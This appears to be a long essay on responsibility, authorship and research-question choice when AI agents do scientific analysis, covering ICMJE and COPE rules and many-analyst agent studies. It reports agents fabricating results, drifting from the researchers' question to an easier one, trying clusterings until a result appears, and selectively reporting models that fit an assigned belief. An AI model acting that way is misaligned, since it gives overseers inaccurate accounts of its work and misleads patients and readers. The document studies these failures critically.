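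Resnik and colleagues say that the humans who use AI agents must take responsibility for them, because it would be morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible when an agent fabricates data or plagiarises. This is a good reason to ensure that someone is responsible, but a weaker reason to think that a particular user deserves blame. Matthias regards it as unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. The disagreement narrows if we distinguish accountability from blame. A rule can require users to explain and correct whatever their agents produce, even when nobody is at fault. Whether a user is also to blame depends on what they knew and could have done.

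### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want engineers to design systems so that the gap does not arise. They start from the principle of *meaningful human control*, which campaigners and governments had developed in debates about autonomous weapons. The principle was popular but vague, so to make it precise they adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it was their own and could respond to reasons. A person with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to go outside and help someone and still be unable to, so the process behind their behaviour does not respond to reasons in the way that responsibility requires.

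Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. We can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. They cite an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

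In the ten-person study, the batches had the same role as the snow. The agent would have reported a disease-specific state even if the disease had no effect on immune cells, because the patients' cells and the controls' cells also differed by batch. The agent also failed to respond to the researchers' reasons. The immunologists do not want to mislead patients, so they would want an analysis to stop once it became clear that disease and batch coincided, but the agent continued.

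The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. An agent might respond to its developer's wish that it finish every task and ignore the immunologists' wish that it be cautious. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral judgement. They also say that people may have to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond. A reasonable threshold for an exploratory plot would be too low for a diagnostic test.

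The *tracing* condition requires that people can always trace the outcome to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases with several people and a machine. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that it will allow the right manoeuvre in an emergency. If the pilot could have done this and did not, responsibility for a collision traces back to that failure. If the pilot did everything reasonable and the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility traces back to the designers.

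The false cell state is easy to trace to a person, because somebody planned the batches before the agent was involved. A harder case would be one where the batches were well planned, but the agent misnamed the cluster because it had replaced one reference collection of cell types with another. That error traces back to the group if they could have told the agent to report such changes and neglected to, or to the developers if the software concealed the change. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, designers are obliged to make it possible for users to check a system.

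A study can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. The original ten-person study failed the tracking condition, so it was not under meaningful human control, but its error still traces back to a person. Someone can therefore be to blame for a result that nobody properly controlled, as the drunk driver is to blame for the crash.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The drunk driver example suggests a simple answer to the responsibility gap: people may become responsible for whatever an agent does by choosing to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a coin toss seems to support this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the outcome will be random and cannot blame the coin afterwards.

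But a person who tosses a coin knows both possible outcomes, and Matthias's operator accepts responsibility for a machine that behaves as the manual describes. No manual lists the choices an AI agent might make while analysing 10,000 cells, so its user accepts responsibility for a much less definite range of outcomes. It would be odd to say that a scientist who took every reasonable precaution deserves the same blame for an unforeseeable error as one who took none.

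A promise can make someone accountable for a result they don't fully control. Before the agent starts, the head of the laboratory can promise to explain the result, correct it if necessary and accept the professional consequences. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend does not, whoever is at fault. A promise doesn't settle blame, which depends on which errors the person could have foreseen and what they did about them. Any scientist should know by now that agents sometimes choose the wrong method, so "the agent did it" is a poor excuse for not having checked the work. It is a better excuse if the scientist checked carefully and the software's records were false.

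### Relying on colleagues and relying on agents

One objection to this standard is that scientists do not apply it to each other. An immunologist who writes a paper with a statistician often cannot check the statistics, and the statistician cannot check the immunology. The philosopher John Hardwig called this *epistemic dependence* in a 1985 paper of that name. Using the example of a physics experiment reported by 99 authors, he argued that it can be rational to believe something because an expert says so, even without the expert's evidence or the ability to assess it. If scientists may depend on colleagues, perhaps they may also depend on an agent.

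This dependence has grown since Hardwig wrote. Habgood-Coote, in *Against Authorship*, reports that the record for a single paper is 5,154 authors. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that for a growing number of important papers, nobody can answer for the whole paper. One person understands the hypothesis, another the data analysis, and a third what happened at one site of a trial. In some sciences, researchers rely on models that earlier scientists built over many years, and nobody can reconstruct all the choices that went into them.

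But when the immunologist relies on the statistician, someone still answers for the statistics. The statistician can say how confident they are and defend the choice of test, and their reputation will suffer if it was careless. No author answers for the whole paper, but together they may cover all of it. If an agent does the statistics, nobody answers for that part of the paper unless a human takes responsibility for it.

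Scientists also depend on instruments, which cannot be held responsible for results. They trust a laboratory analyser because someone has validated it against reference standards, and Lotz and Wenzel point out that nobody then re-checks it at every use. This works because the analyser has a fixed task, whereas an agent receives a different task each time. Developers can validate each tool the agent uses, such as an image-analysis program, but this does not validate the agent's decision about which tool to use and what data to give it. An agent cannot answer for its work as a colleague can, and it has no fixed task for which it could be validated like an instrument, so a person has to check its decisions and take responsibility for the result.

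### When no human qualifies as an author

Authorship is the hardest case because it combines credit for the work with responsibility for it, and an agent can separate them. Medical journals largely follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An author must meet all four of its criteria:

- making a substantial contribution to the work, for instance to its conception or design
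- drafting the paper or reviewing its intellectual content
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work

ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. The new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, tells authors not to list or cite an AI system as an author. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that such tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Humans are responsible for anything they submit, and they must disclose in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI.

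The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, had reached the same position earlier. COPE (2023) holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including the parts an AI tool produced. It adds that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements because they are not legal entities. Granting them legal personhood would remove that objection, but authors would still be responsible for their manuscripts. COPE's later guidelines recommend retraction when there are serious concerns about accountability for the research, and list undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

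These rules work well when people do most of the research. But suppose an immunologist only gives an agent a public dataset, asks for something publishable and approves the draft. The agent did the substantial work and wrote the paper, but it cannot approve the final version or be accountable for it. The immunologist can do both, but made no substantial contribution. Together they meet all four criteria, but neither does alone, so the paper has no eligible author.

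One proposal is to list the AI agent as an author. *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025) describes a conference that required its papers to have AI authors. The organisers argued that the usual ban on AI authors encourages researchers to hide what AI contributed. Other critics of the ban say that an agent left off the author list is a ghost author, like a writer whom a company pays but does not credit.

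Resnik and colleagues reply that calling an agent a ghost author assumes it has the rights and duties of a human author, which is what the critics need to prove. They would describe the agent's contribution in the methods section, as scientists do with other tools. They also suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, like the serial number of a microscope, so that researchers could check whether a particular system tends to make a certain error. These measures would provide the openness that the conference organisers want without making the agent an author. However, researchers who expect reviewers to look down on AI use would still have a motive to hide it.

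Levy sets out three options. Journals could drop accountability as a criterion, in which case some AI systems may already deserve authorship. They could enforce the ICMJE criteria strictly, which would exclude AI systems along with many scientists who now count as authors. Or they could require each author to be accountable only for their own contribution, which Levy considers the least disruptive choice and which would still exclude AI. This last option suits large human teams, but it does not help with the immunologist's paper, where the agent made the contribution that matters.

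Another approach is to count the immunologist as the author after all. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues observe that some senior scientists guide a project and vouch for its integrity without writing any of the paper. They argue that a person who uses a language model under certain conditions is in a similar position, and that journals should either accept such people as authors or fundamentally revise their criteria. The comparison is persuasive for someone who directs an agent closely, but much less so for the immunologist, who guided nothing after the initial request.

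The case would not arise if humans were involved early, as Resnik and colleagues urge. One objection to their position is that nobody can reliably tell who or what wrote a text. They reply that editors could never reliably detect human ghostwriters either, and that this did not make ghostwriting acceptable.

The philosopher Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that the paper without an author is a pseudo-problem. He thinks a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. In his view, anyone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved a manuscript can give that warrant, however the manuscript was written, and universities and funders can work out who deserves the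 credit.

Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, objects to how such an arrangement assigns credit. He argues that scholars who submit an AI-generated text under their own names make a misleading claim, even if they disclose how they produced it, because they did not do the research. He proposes a new type of article, the Research-Discovery Report, whose author takes credit for reporting a discovery. The author would submit the prompts, describe the method and check whatever is easy to check, including the references.

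Schuklenk and Ryan both separate credit from accountability, so the immunologist's paper could be published without pretending that the immunologist did the work, but neither proposal makes the paper reliable. If it reported the false cell state, its references could all be genuine and its prompts complete, and checking these easy parts would not reveal the error. To vouch for the paper honestly, the guarantor would have to examine how the original laboratory divided its samples between the batches and understand why that matters.

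## Choosing the research question

The error in the immunologists' paper began before the agent ran any commands, when the laboratory put all the patients' samples in one batch. Nobody had checked whether the samples could answer the group's question. Choosing a question involves four decisions, which people often treat as one when they say an AI system "came up with the idea".

Setting an *aim* means deciding what to find out and for whose benefit. The immunologists want to know how a disease alters immune cells in the blood, in the hope of treating it. A *hypothesis* is a possible answer that could turn out to be false, for example that patients have more of a certain inflammatory cell because one gene stays switched on. *Ranking* sets the order in which the group will pay to test its hypotheses. Finally, the group must turn its question into an *estimand*, an exact quantity to estimate.

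An estimand specifies a population, a comparison and a measure. The immunologists might estimate how much the average share of immune cells in the inflammatory state differs between untreated adults with the disease and healthy adults of the same age. Changing any of the three parts changes the question. If the immunologists include patients who already take steroids, a difference may reflect the drug. If they measure how active certain genes are within the inflammatory cells, they could find a difference even when patients and controls have equal numbers of those cells.

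People should set the study's aim, while agents can propose hypotheses freely. People and agents should share the ranking of hypotheses, because it depends partly on facts and partly on what is worth doing. An agent can also draft the estimand, but a person should approve it, because the choice of population determines whom the result will serve. Leaving out everyone over 75 may give cleaner data, but if the disease mostly affects old people, researchers will learn little about most patients. This is a good reason for Ang and colleagues' rule that a person must approve any change to the study population or the primary estimand.

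### Who should set the aim

The argument for keeping aims in human hands has three premises.

1. Choosing an aim means judging whose needs matter and what is worth the cost.
2. Whoever makes that judgement with other people's money and samples should be answerable to them.
3. An AI agent cannot be answerable to them.
4. Therefore people who are answerable should set the aim.

The first premise is easy to see in medicine. A laboratory with one grant could study either a common disease that causes mild discomfort or a rare one that kills children. The number of people with each disease is relevant but does not settle the choice. The second premise describes an ideal that science only partly meets. A funder can refuse the next grant and an ethics committee can refuse a study, but patients usually have little say. The third premise follows because an AI agent cannot bear the consequences of a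 bad choice.

This argument does not assume that people choose research questions better than machines, though some scientists think they do. Ross King writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that humans remain superior at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". King built Adam, a robot that made discoveries about yeast in the 2000s, and wants to automate much more of science, so he has no obvious motive to overstate human ability. Even if better models overturn his claim, that would not by itself make an AI agent answerable to patients.

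One objection is that fashion, funding and the limits of equipment already distort what scientists choose to study, and that an outside suggestion might correct this. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes a study of liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, that gives this objection some support. The Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz chose two drugs to test because they featured prominently in the fibrosis literature, and neither worked. Google's Co-Scientist, a multi-agent system that generates and ranks hypotheses, proposed three others. Two of them worked, including one that only a handful of papers had linked to the disease.

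However, an agent that learns from published papers also picks up the research fashions that shaped them. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their system relies on open-access papers and has access to few negative results. They also warn that such systems could make research directions more alike, which seems likely if thousands of laboratories consult the same few models. The objection is a better reason to give patients more influence over research than to give agents more. An agent could still help by listing diseases that receive little funding relative to the harm they cause.

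### Whether agents propose better hypotheses

Agents may propose better hypotheses than researchers do. An experiment can refute a hypothesis whoever proposed it, so there is little reason to reserve this task for people if agents do it well. But that is not a reason to let agents set the aims of the research.

It is less clear how good the AI systems' proposals are. Gottweis and colleagues asked biomedical experts to rank proposals from four AI systems on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The experts rated its proposals 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. In a separate comparison, Co-Scientist outscored the experts' own best guesses, but the scores came from Co-Scientist's own tournament for ranking ideas. The rival models in both comparisons date from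 early 2025 or before.

Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) ran a harder and more recent test in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*. They took mechanisms from papers in 14 scientific fields and built datasets in which a known mechanism produced the observations. The agents saw the data and proposed explanations in their own words. Xie and colleagues scored each explanation by what it implied about conditions withheld from the agents, which is a fairer test than asking whether an idea sounds plausible. They found a substantial gap between the agents' hypotheses and the true mechanisms.

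### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Several teams have tested AI-generated hypotheses in the laboratory. Besides the Co-Scientist studies, the best-known case is Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse that Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) and Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026) describe two cases from September 2026, the second from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

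| Case | Who set the aim | Who picked the candidates | What was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first round | Google's team | Oncologists chose 5 of the 30 top-ranked drugs | 3 of 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, second round | Google's team | Experts took the top 3 from a list the system ranked without their feedback | 1 of 3 inhibited several lines of leukaemia cells |
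| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Peltz | Co-Scientist proposed and ranked; accounts differ on the final selection | 2 of 3 reduced fibrosis in human liver cells |
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer in bacteria | Microbiologists who already knew the answer | Co-Scientist | Its top hypothesis matched their unpublished result |
| Robin, a cause of blindness | FutureHouse's team | Robin | A glaucoma drug helped retinal cells clear debris |
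| Claude agents, DNA of viruses | Anthropic's team | Claude agents, with high-level human direction | An enzyme system of unknown function |
| Chalmers system, yeast | Researchers limited it to yeast biology | The system | New findings about yeast, which the announcement does not specify |

People set the broad aim in every case. The Chalmers system had the most freedom because it identified its own questions. But researchers had first built a laboratory for brewer's yeast and given the system information about the yeast's genome, metabolism and earlier studies. King, the study's senior author, told Wik that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities.

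The leukaemia results are promising but preliminary. Binimetinib, the most potent drug in the first round, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which nobody has shown to work. In the second round, the successful drug, KIRA6, inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at about an eighteenth of the dose needed to inhibit non-leukaemic control cells. But two of the other three lines needed roughly five to ten times the control cells' dose, so a dose high enough to inhibit them would harm the control cells more. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence for the hypotheses tested, not as evidence that the drugs work in patients.

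The fibrosis study is the only one of these that compares AI proposals with a scientist's own in the same experiment, but it tested only five drugs. If two of them work and chance alone determined who proposed which, there would be a 30% chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three picks. It is also unclear how much the system decided. Google DeepMind credits it with selecting the drugs, but Gottweis and colleagues report that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses about which gene-regulating proteins to target, and that the system then identified drugs for them.

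The gene-transfer case is a narrower test than its fame suggests, because the microbiologists had already found a question that was worth asking and had an answer. They had discovered that certain pieces of DNA, some carrying antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between bacterial species by acquiring tails from different viruses. When asked how the spread happens, Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism in two days, which is impressive.

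Robin did more of the work between the question and the result. It proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf debris. People tested ten molecules, and Robin analysed the results, found one that helped, then proposed an experiment to learn why. Ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, was the best drug in a second round. Rodriques and colleagues say the "intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". But FutureHouse had chosen the disease, and its researchers conceded that the idea was not a bold leap and needed more validation, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls both Robin's and Co-Scientist's hypotheses largely straightforward, of the form "this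 drug will work for that".

Novelty is hard to judge because a search of papers and databases can miss work in progress. In Anthropic's search for unknown protein families, about 950 Claude agents found an enzyme system whose layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene editing. A biologist in Copenhagen says his team had already studied the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Whether a question is worth pursuing depends partly on who else is pursuing it, and researchers often learn that by talking to colleagues.

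### Agents propose and people select

In most of these cases, agents propose hypotheses and people decide which to test. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, in which AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against new results while scientists choose the experiments. This arrangement uses an agent's wide reading and lets people decide how to spend the money.

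Researchers who select among an AI agent's proposals can also apply knowledge that the agent lacks. The University of Melbourne's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* describes a study of amniotic fluid in which an AI system concluded that cells sort proteins differently as pregnancy advances. The researchers saw that this conclusion rested on few samples and suggested a simpler explanation, that different tissues contribute to the fluid at different stages. The system had also suggested biomarkers that the researchers had not prioritised, so its proposals were worth reading even though they rejected the main one.

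Whoever writes the shortlist shapes the choice. Google's team gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs to search for new uses against cancer, and the oncologists in the first leukaemia round saw 30 candidates. They chose among those 30 but did not decide which drugs to exclude. By default, Co-Scientist evaluates hypotheses on criteria that include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* explains that it also turns the user's goal into constraints and evaluation criteria. A scientist who cares about the price of a treatment, or about patients whom earlier research neglected, has to say so at the start, or good candidates may never reach the shortlist.

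Any ranking of research questions requires value judgements. Suppose one drug has a 30 per cent chance of working and would spare many people a mild rash, while another has a 5 per cent chance and would save a few children's lives. An AI agent may estimate those chances better than a person, but ranking the drugs also requires judging how many rashes matter as much as a child's life.

People also exclude research questions when they draw up shortlists. A supervisor who offers a student three topics has ruled out all the others, often without saying why. When an agent draws up the shortlist, however, researchers can check what it excluded with little effort. They can write down their criteria and their own candidates before they see the agent's list, then inspect a random sample of the hypotheses it rejected. If they would have shortlisted several of these, the criteria need changing.

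Readers of the finished paper usually cannot tell where the shortlist of research questions came from. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, even though AI now helps some researchers decide what to study.

### When the question changes during the work

A researcher can set the aim and still get an answer to a different question, because an AI agent may gradually replace the original biological question with an easier computational task as it revises its plan. Ang and colleagues call this *objective drift*.

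In the ten-person study, the researchers asked what the disease does to immune cells. The agent might turn this into "which cells differ between patients and controls?", and then into "which clustering settings produce a cluster made up mostly of patients' cells?" Each new question seems a reasonable step towards answering the one before. But the agent can answer the last one by trying settings until it gets such a cluster, and then present the result in its draft as an answer to the original question.

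Drift is more likely when essential facts about the study, such as exclusion criteria or the pairing of samples, drop out of the information the agent is working with, a failure Ang and colleagues describe as *context loss*. Without the batch labels, an agent has no indication that a difference between groups may have a technical cause. Both problems have time to develop during long runs. The agent described in *OpenScientist*, for example, takes a request in ordinary language and by default completes ten rounds of research on its own.

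Changing the question is sometimes right. Scientists often start with one question and find a better one. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes a system, SAGA, that can revise its goal when early results suggest that the original one is unproductive. The people responsible should know about such a change and agree to it. Scientists need to be able to steer a system when new evidence changes which questions are worth pursuing, which Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) identifies as a hard design problem.

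Requiring approval for changes to the estimand may not catch drift, because an agent that has drifted may not notice the change and so will not ask for approval. It is safer for the researchers to write the estimand down before the analysis starts and for a reviewer to compare it, at fixed points, with the quantity that the latest result estimates.

### A question that these data cannot answer

Such a comparison would have stopped the ten-person study early. The group wanted to estimate the effect of the disease, but its samples fell into the two batches like this:

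| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5 | 0 |
| Controls | 0 | 5 |

Preparing and sequencing samples on different days, or with different chemicals, can change the measured gene activity. Call the effect of the disease on the share of inflammatory cells *d*, and the effect of being in batch 1 instead of batch 2 *b*. Leaving chance aside, the difference between patients and controls is then

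*d* + *b*.

Suppose the patients' average is 12 percentage points higher. The disease might account for all 12 points, or the batch might. The disease might also add 20 points while the batch subtracts 8. All three explanations fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this *complete confounding* and say that the data do not *identify* *d*.

No analysis of these samples alone can fix this. Sequencing more cells or recruiting more people in the same arrangement would measure the combined effect of disease and batch more precisely, but would not separate the two. Software that removes differences between batches would not help either, because the difference between the batches is also the difference between patients and controls. The software could remove a real effect of the disease along with the technical one.

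If the laboratory had put three patients and two controls in the first batch, and two patients and three controls in the second, the group could have compared patients with controls within each batch. Everyone in a batch shares its technical effect, so *b* would cancel out. The group would then be estimating the right quantity, although imprecisely with only ten people.

An agent can produce the two-by-two table in seconds if the sample list includes batch labels. Ang and colleagues would have the agent respond to complete confounding with *abstention*, withholding the claim about the disease and explaining why. It could still describe the cells it found or check data quality. It should not keep trying new clusterings until the patients' cells stand out more clearly.

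The researchers then have to decide what to do about their question. If frozen cells remain, the researchers can process them again in new batches that each include both patients' and controls' samples. If none remain, they can ask the patients for more blood, which costs money and imposes on people who are ill. They can look for data from a better-designed study at another laboratory, or narrow the question to one these samples can address, such as how much the five patients differ from each other. They can also abandon the project.

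An agent can list these options and estimate their costs, and a statistician can confirm that the original comparison cannot be fixed. The head of the laboratory should choose after consulting the clinician who knows the patients, because the choice depends on how much the answer is worth to the patients and the funder. If the group narrows the question, the paper should state the new question and should not attribute any difference between patients and controls to the disease.

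## Choosing the methods

If the laboratory had spread patients and controls across both batches, the samples would have been good enough for a rough answer to the immunologists' question. Someone would still have had to choose the methods, and more than one choice would have been reasonable.

An analyst estimating how the disease changes the share of immune cells in the inflammatory state might consider three quality thresholds, two programs for removing doublets, two ways of adjusting for batch, four clustering resolutions, two reference collections for naming the clusters and two ways of averaging the shares. Combining these options gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 192 analyses of the same ten samples.

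A competent analyst could defend a minimum of either 200 or 500 active genes per cell, and that single choice can decide the result. If inflamed cells are fragile, they may show few active genes. The lower minimum would keep most of them and reveal a clear excess of them in patients, while the higher one would discard most of them and much of the excess.

Statisticians use the term *forking paths* for the many defensible analysis choices that can lead from the same data to different results. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who described the problem in 2013, argued that it can undermine a p-value even when the analyst runs only one test. A p-value has its usual meaning only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Someone who looks at the clusters and then picks the most sensible-looking clustering resolution might have picked another if the data had been different,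 so the p-value no longer meets that condition, even though nobody has cheated.

Trying analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05, known as p-hacking, makes a false positive more likely. If there is no real effect, ten independent tests have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one such p-value. Ten analyses of one dataset overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above the 5 per cent that readers assume.

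Biomedical researchers choose different methods to answer the same question. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes how 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, and the differences affected their conclusions.

### Opposing beliefs about the same data

Studies of human teams usually record only the analysis each team reported. An AI agent can log every analysis it tries, so researchers can see how it arrived at the one it reports. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used such logs in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* to study how an analyst's beliefs affect the result. Zou is also one of the developers of CellVoyager.

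The researchers chose four disputed questions about the effects of immigration on public support for welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance of two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index (BMI). For each question, they wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of a scientist's beliefs, and gave each persona to 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 160 agents. Both sides of each question received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and nobody told them to reach a particular result.

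The gut question is the closest to the immunologists' work. Firmicutes and Bacteroidetes are two large groups of gut bacteria, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether the ratio between them is linked to obesity. The agents analysed data on 5,912 people from the American Gut Project, a public collection of data on people's gut microbes and other characteristics. Agents given a persona that believed in the link reported larger effects than agents given a sceptical one. Miao and colleagues compared the size of the effects but not their direction, so the result shows that belief led agents to stronger findings, but not that the believers agreed on which way the ratio matters.

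Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, reviewed the results so far and decided what to try next. After the tenth round it chose one of its 100 models to report. Miao and colleagues could therefore separate bias in exploration (which models an agent tries) from bias in selection (which model it reports). During exploration, opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions in round one, but the gap widened as the rounds went on. At selection, the reported model was closer to the agent's assigned belief on every question than the average model from its last round.

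The logs from the immigration question show how exploration can go wrong even when each step looks reasonable. Two agents with opposing beliefs fitted almost the same simple model and found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained the result, and adjusted for them. The suspicion was sensible, but the agent had more reason to act on it because the result contradicted its belief.

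The two sides' average estimates on this question differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. A gap of 0.008 remained, so the agents' choices could produce opposing findings from noise.

Few of the 160 reports contained an obvious mistake. A different model, GPT-5.4, checked them for methodological errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, three to each, without knowing that an AI agent had produced them. Thirty-one of the 40 passed by majority, though the reviewers often disagreed. They saw a summary of the chosen model, roughly what a published paper would give, but not the 99 models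 the agent had left out, so even a perfect reviewer could not have detected selection.

The personas probably had more influence than a scientist who mentions a hunch once. In their personas, the agents were told to trust their own judgement about which findings were "most credible and important", and the instructions for every round began with a request to recall their perspective.

### Beliefs and instructions

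In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the pressure on the agents in smaller steps. Their agents ran on four models and tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows down programmers, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The researchers fixed the estimand in advance. Another AI system read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected those with invented results or invalid methods, which left 3,303.

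Of the five personas, one was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. The fourth asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking persona than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The audit rejected 57 per cent of the runs with the p-hacking persona and 23 per cent of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

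This seems to conflict with the gut study, where a stated belief was enough. The most likely explanation is that a belief has more influence when the agent can try many models. Miao and colleagues also found almost no gap in the first round, but the gap grew as their agents fitted more models and saw their earlier results. Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to fit 100 models and pick one. If this explanation is right, a scientist's hunch does little harm in a single analysis but much more when an agent can keep trying new models.

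The request in the running example falls between these conditions. The immunologists asked their agent to find what distinguishes the patients from the controls, which assumes that something does. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts along with their data and code. A reader who saw this prompt would have reason to ask how many clusterings the agent tried.

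### Where agents branch

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, September 2026) examined which choices matter by mapping the decisions in 204 of the referee analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents and 19 by human teams. The analyses contained 3,946 decisions, about 18 each, at 317 separate forks. Only 17 forks were both common and seriously contested. Of all the choices, how an agent calculated standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, best accounted for whether it declared the hypothesis supported. This finding is observational, and agents that made one choice tended to make certain others too, so the difference may not be due to standard errors alone.

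Balaji and colleagues also found that 7 to 9 per cent of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so someone who reads only the report cannot see them. The figure is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one test when a different model compared the code with the text.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used 150 AI agents to repeat a study in which 164 human teams had tested hypotheses about financial markets. One question was whether trading in a large fund had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6 per cent. Every agent's estimate was statistically significant. Neither group had made a mistake, because they had answered slightly different questions.

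The agents' choice of method depended heavily on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of measures, while every agent on Claude Opus 4.6 used another. A laboratory that chooses a model may therefore be choosing a method without knowing it. The agents also used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58 per cent of the human teams had used a different approach based on relative changes. Gao and Xiao point out that the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

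After the agents reviewed each other's work in writing, 42 per cent changed their measures, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. When the agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, many copied them, and agreement reached by copying is no evidence that the method is right. When measuring trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those using shares switched to dollars.

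| Study | Models that ran the analyses | Models that checked or mapped them |
|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B, Qwen3 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 in a repeat | GPT-5.4 |
| Balaji and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (runs from Bertran and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus |
| Gao and Xiao, market study | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex in a repeat | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
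| Gao and Xiao, ten published papers | Claude Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Sol in a repeat | Claude Opus 5; GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in repeats |

Most of these models are no longer the strongest available, and none of the four studies used single-cell data, so the percentages may not apply to an immunology group's agent. The underlying problem will probably remain, because some questions have more than one correct option, however well a model reasons.

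### The m-value

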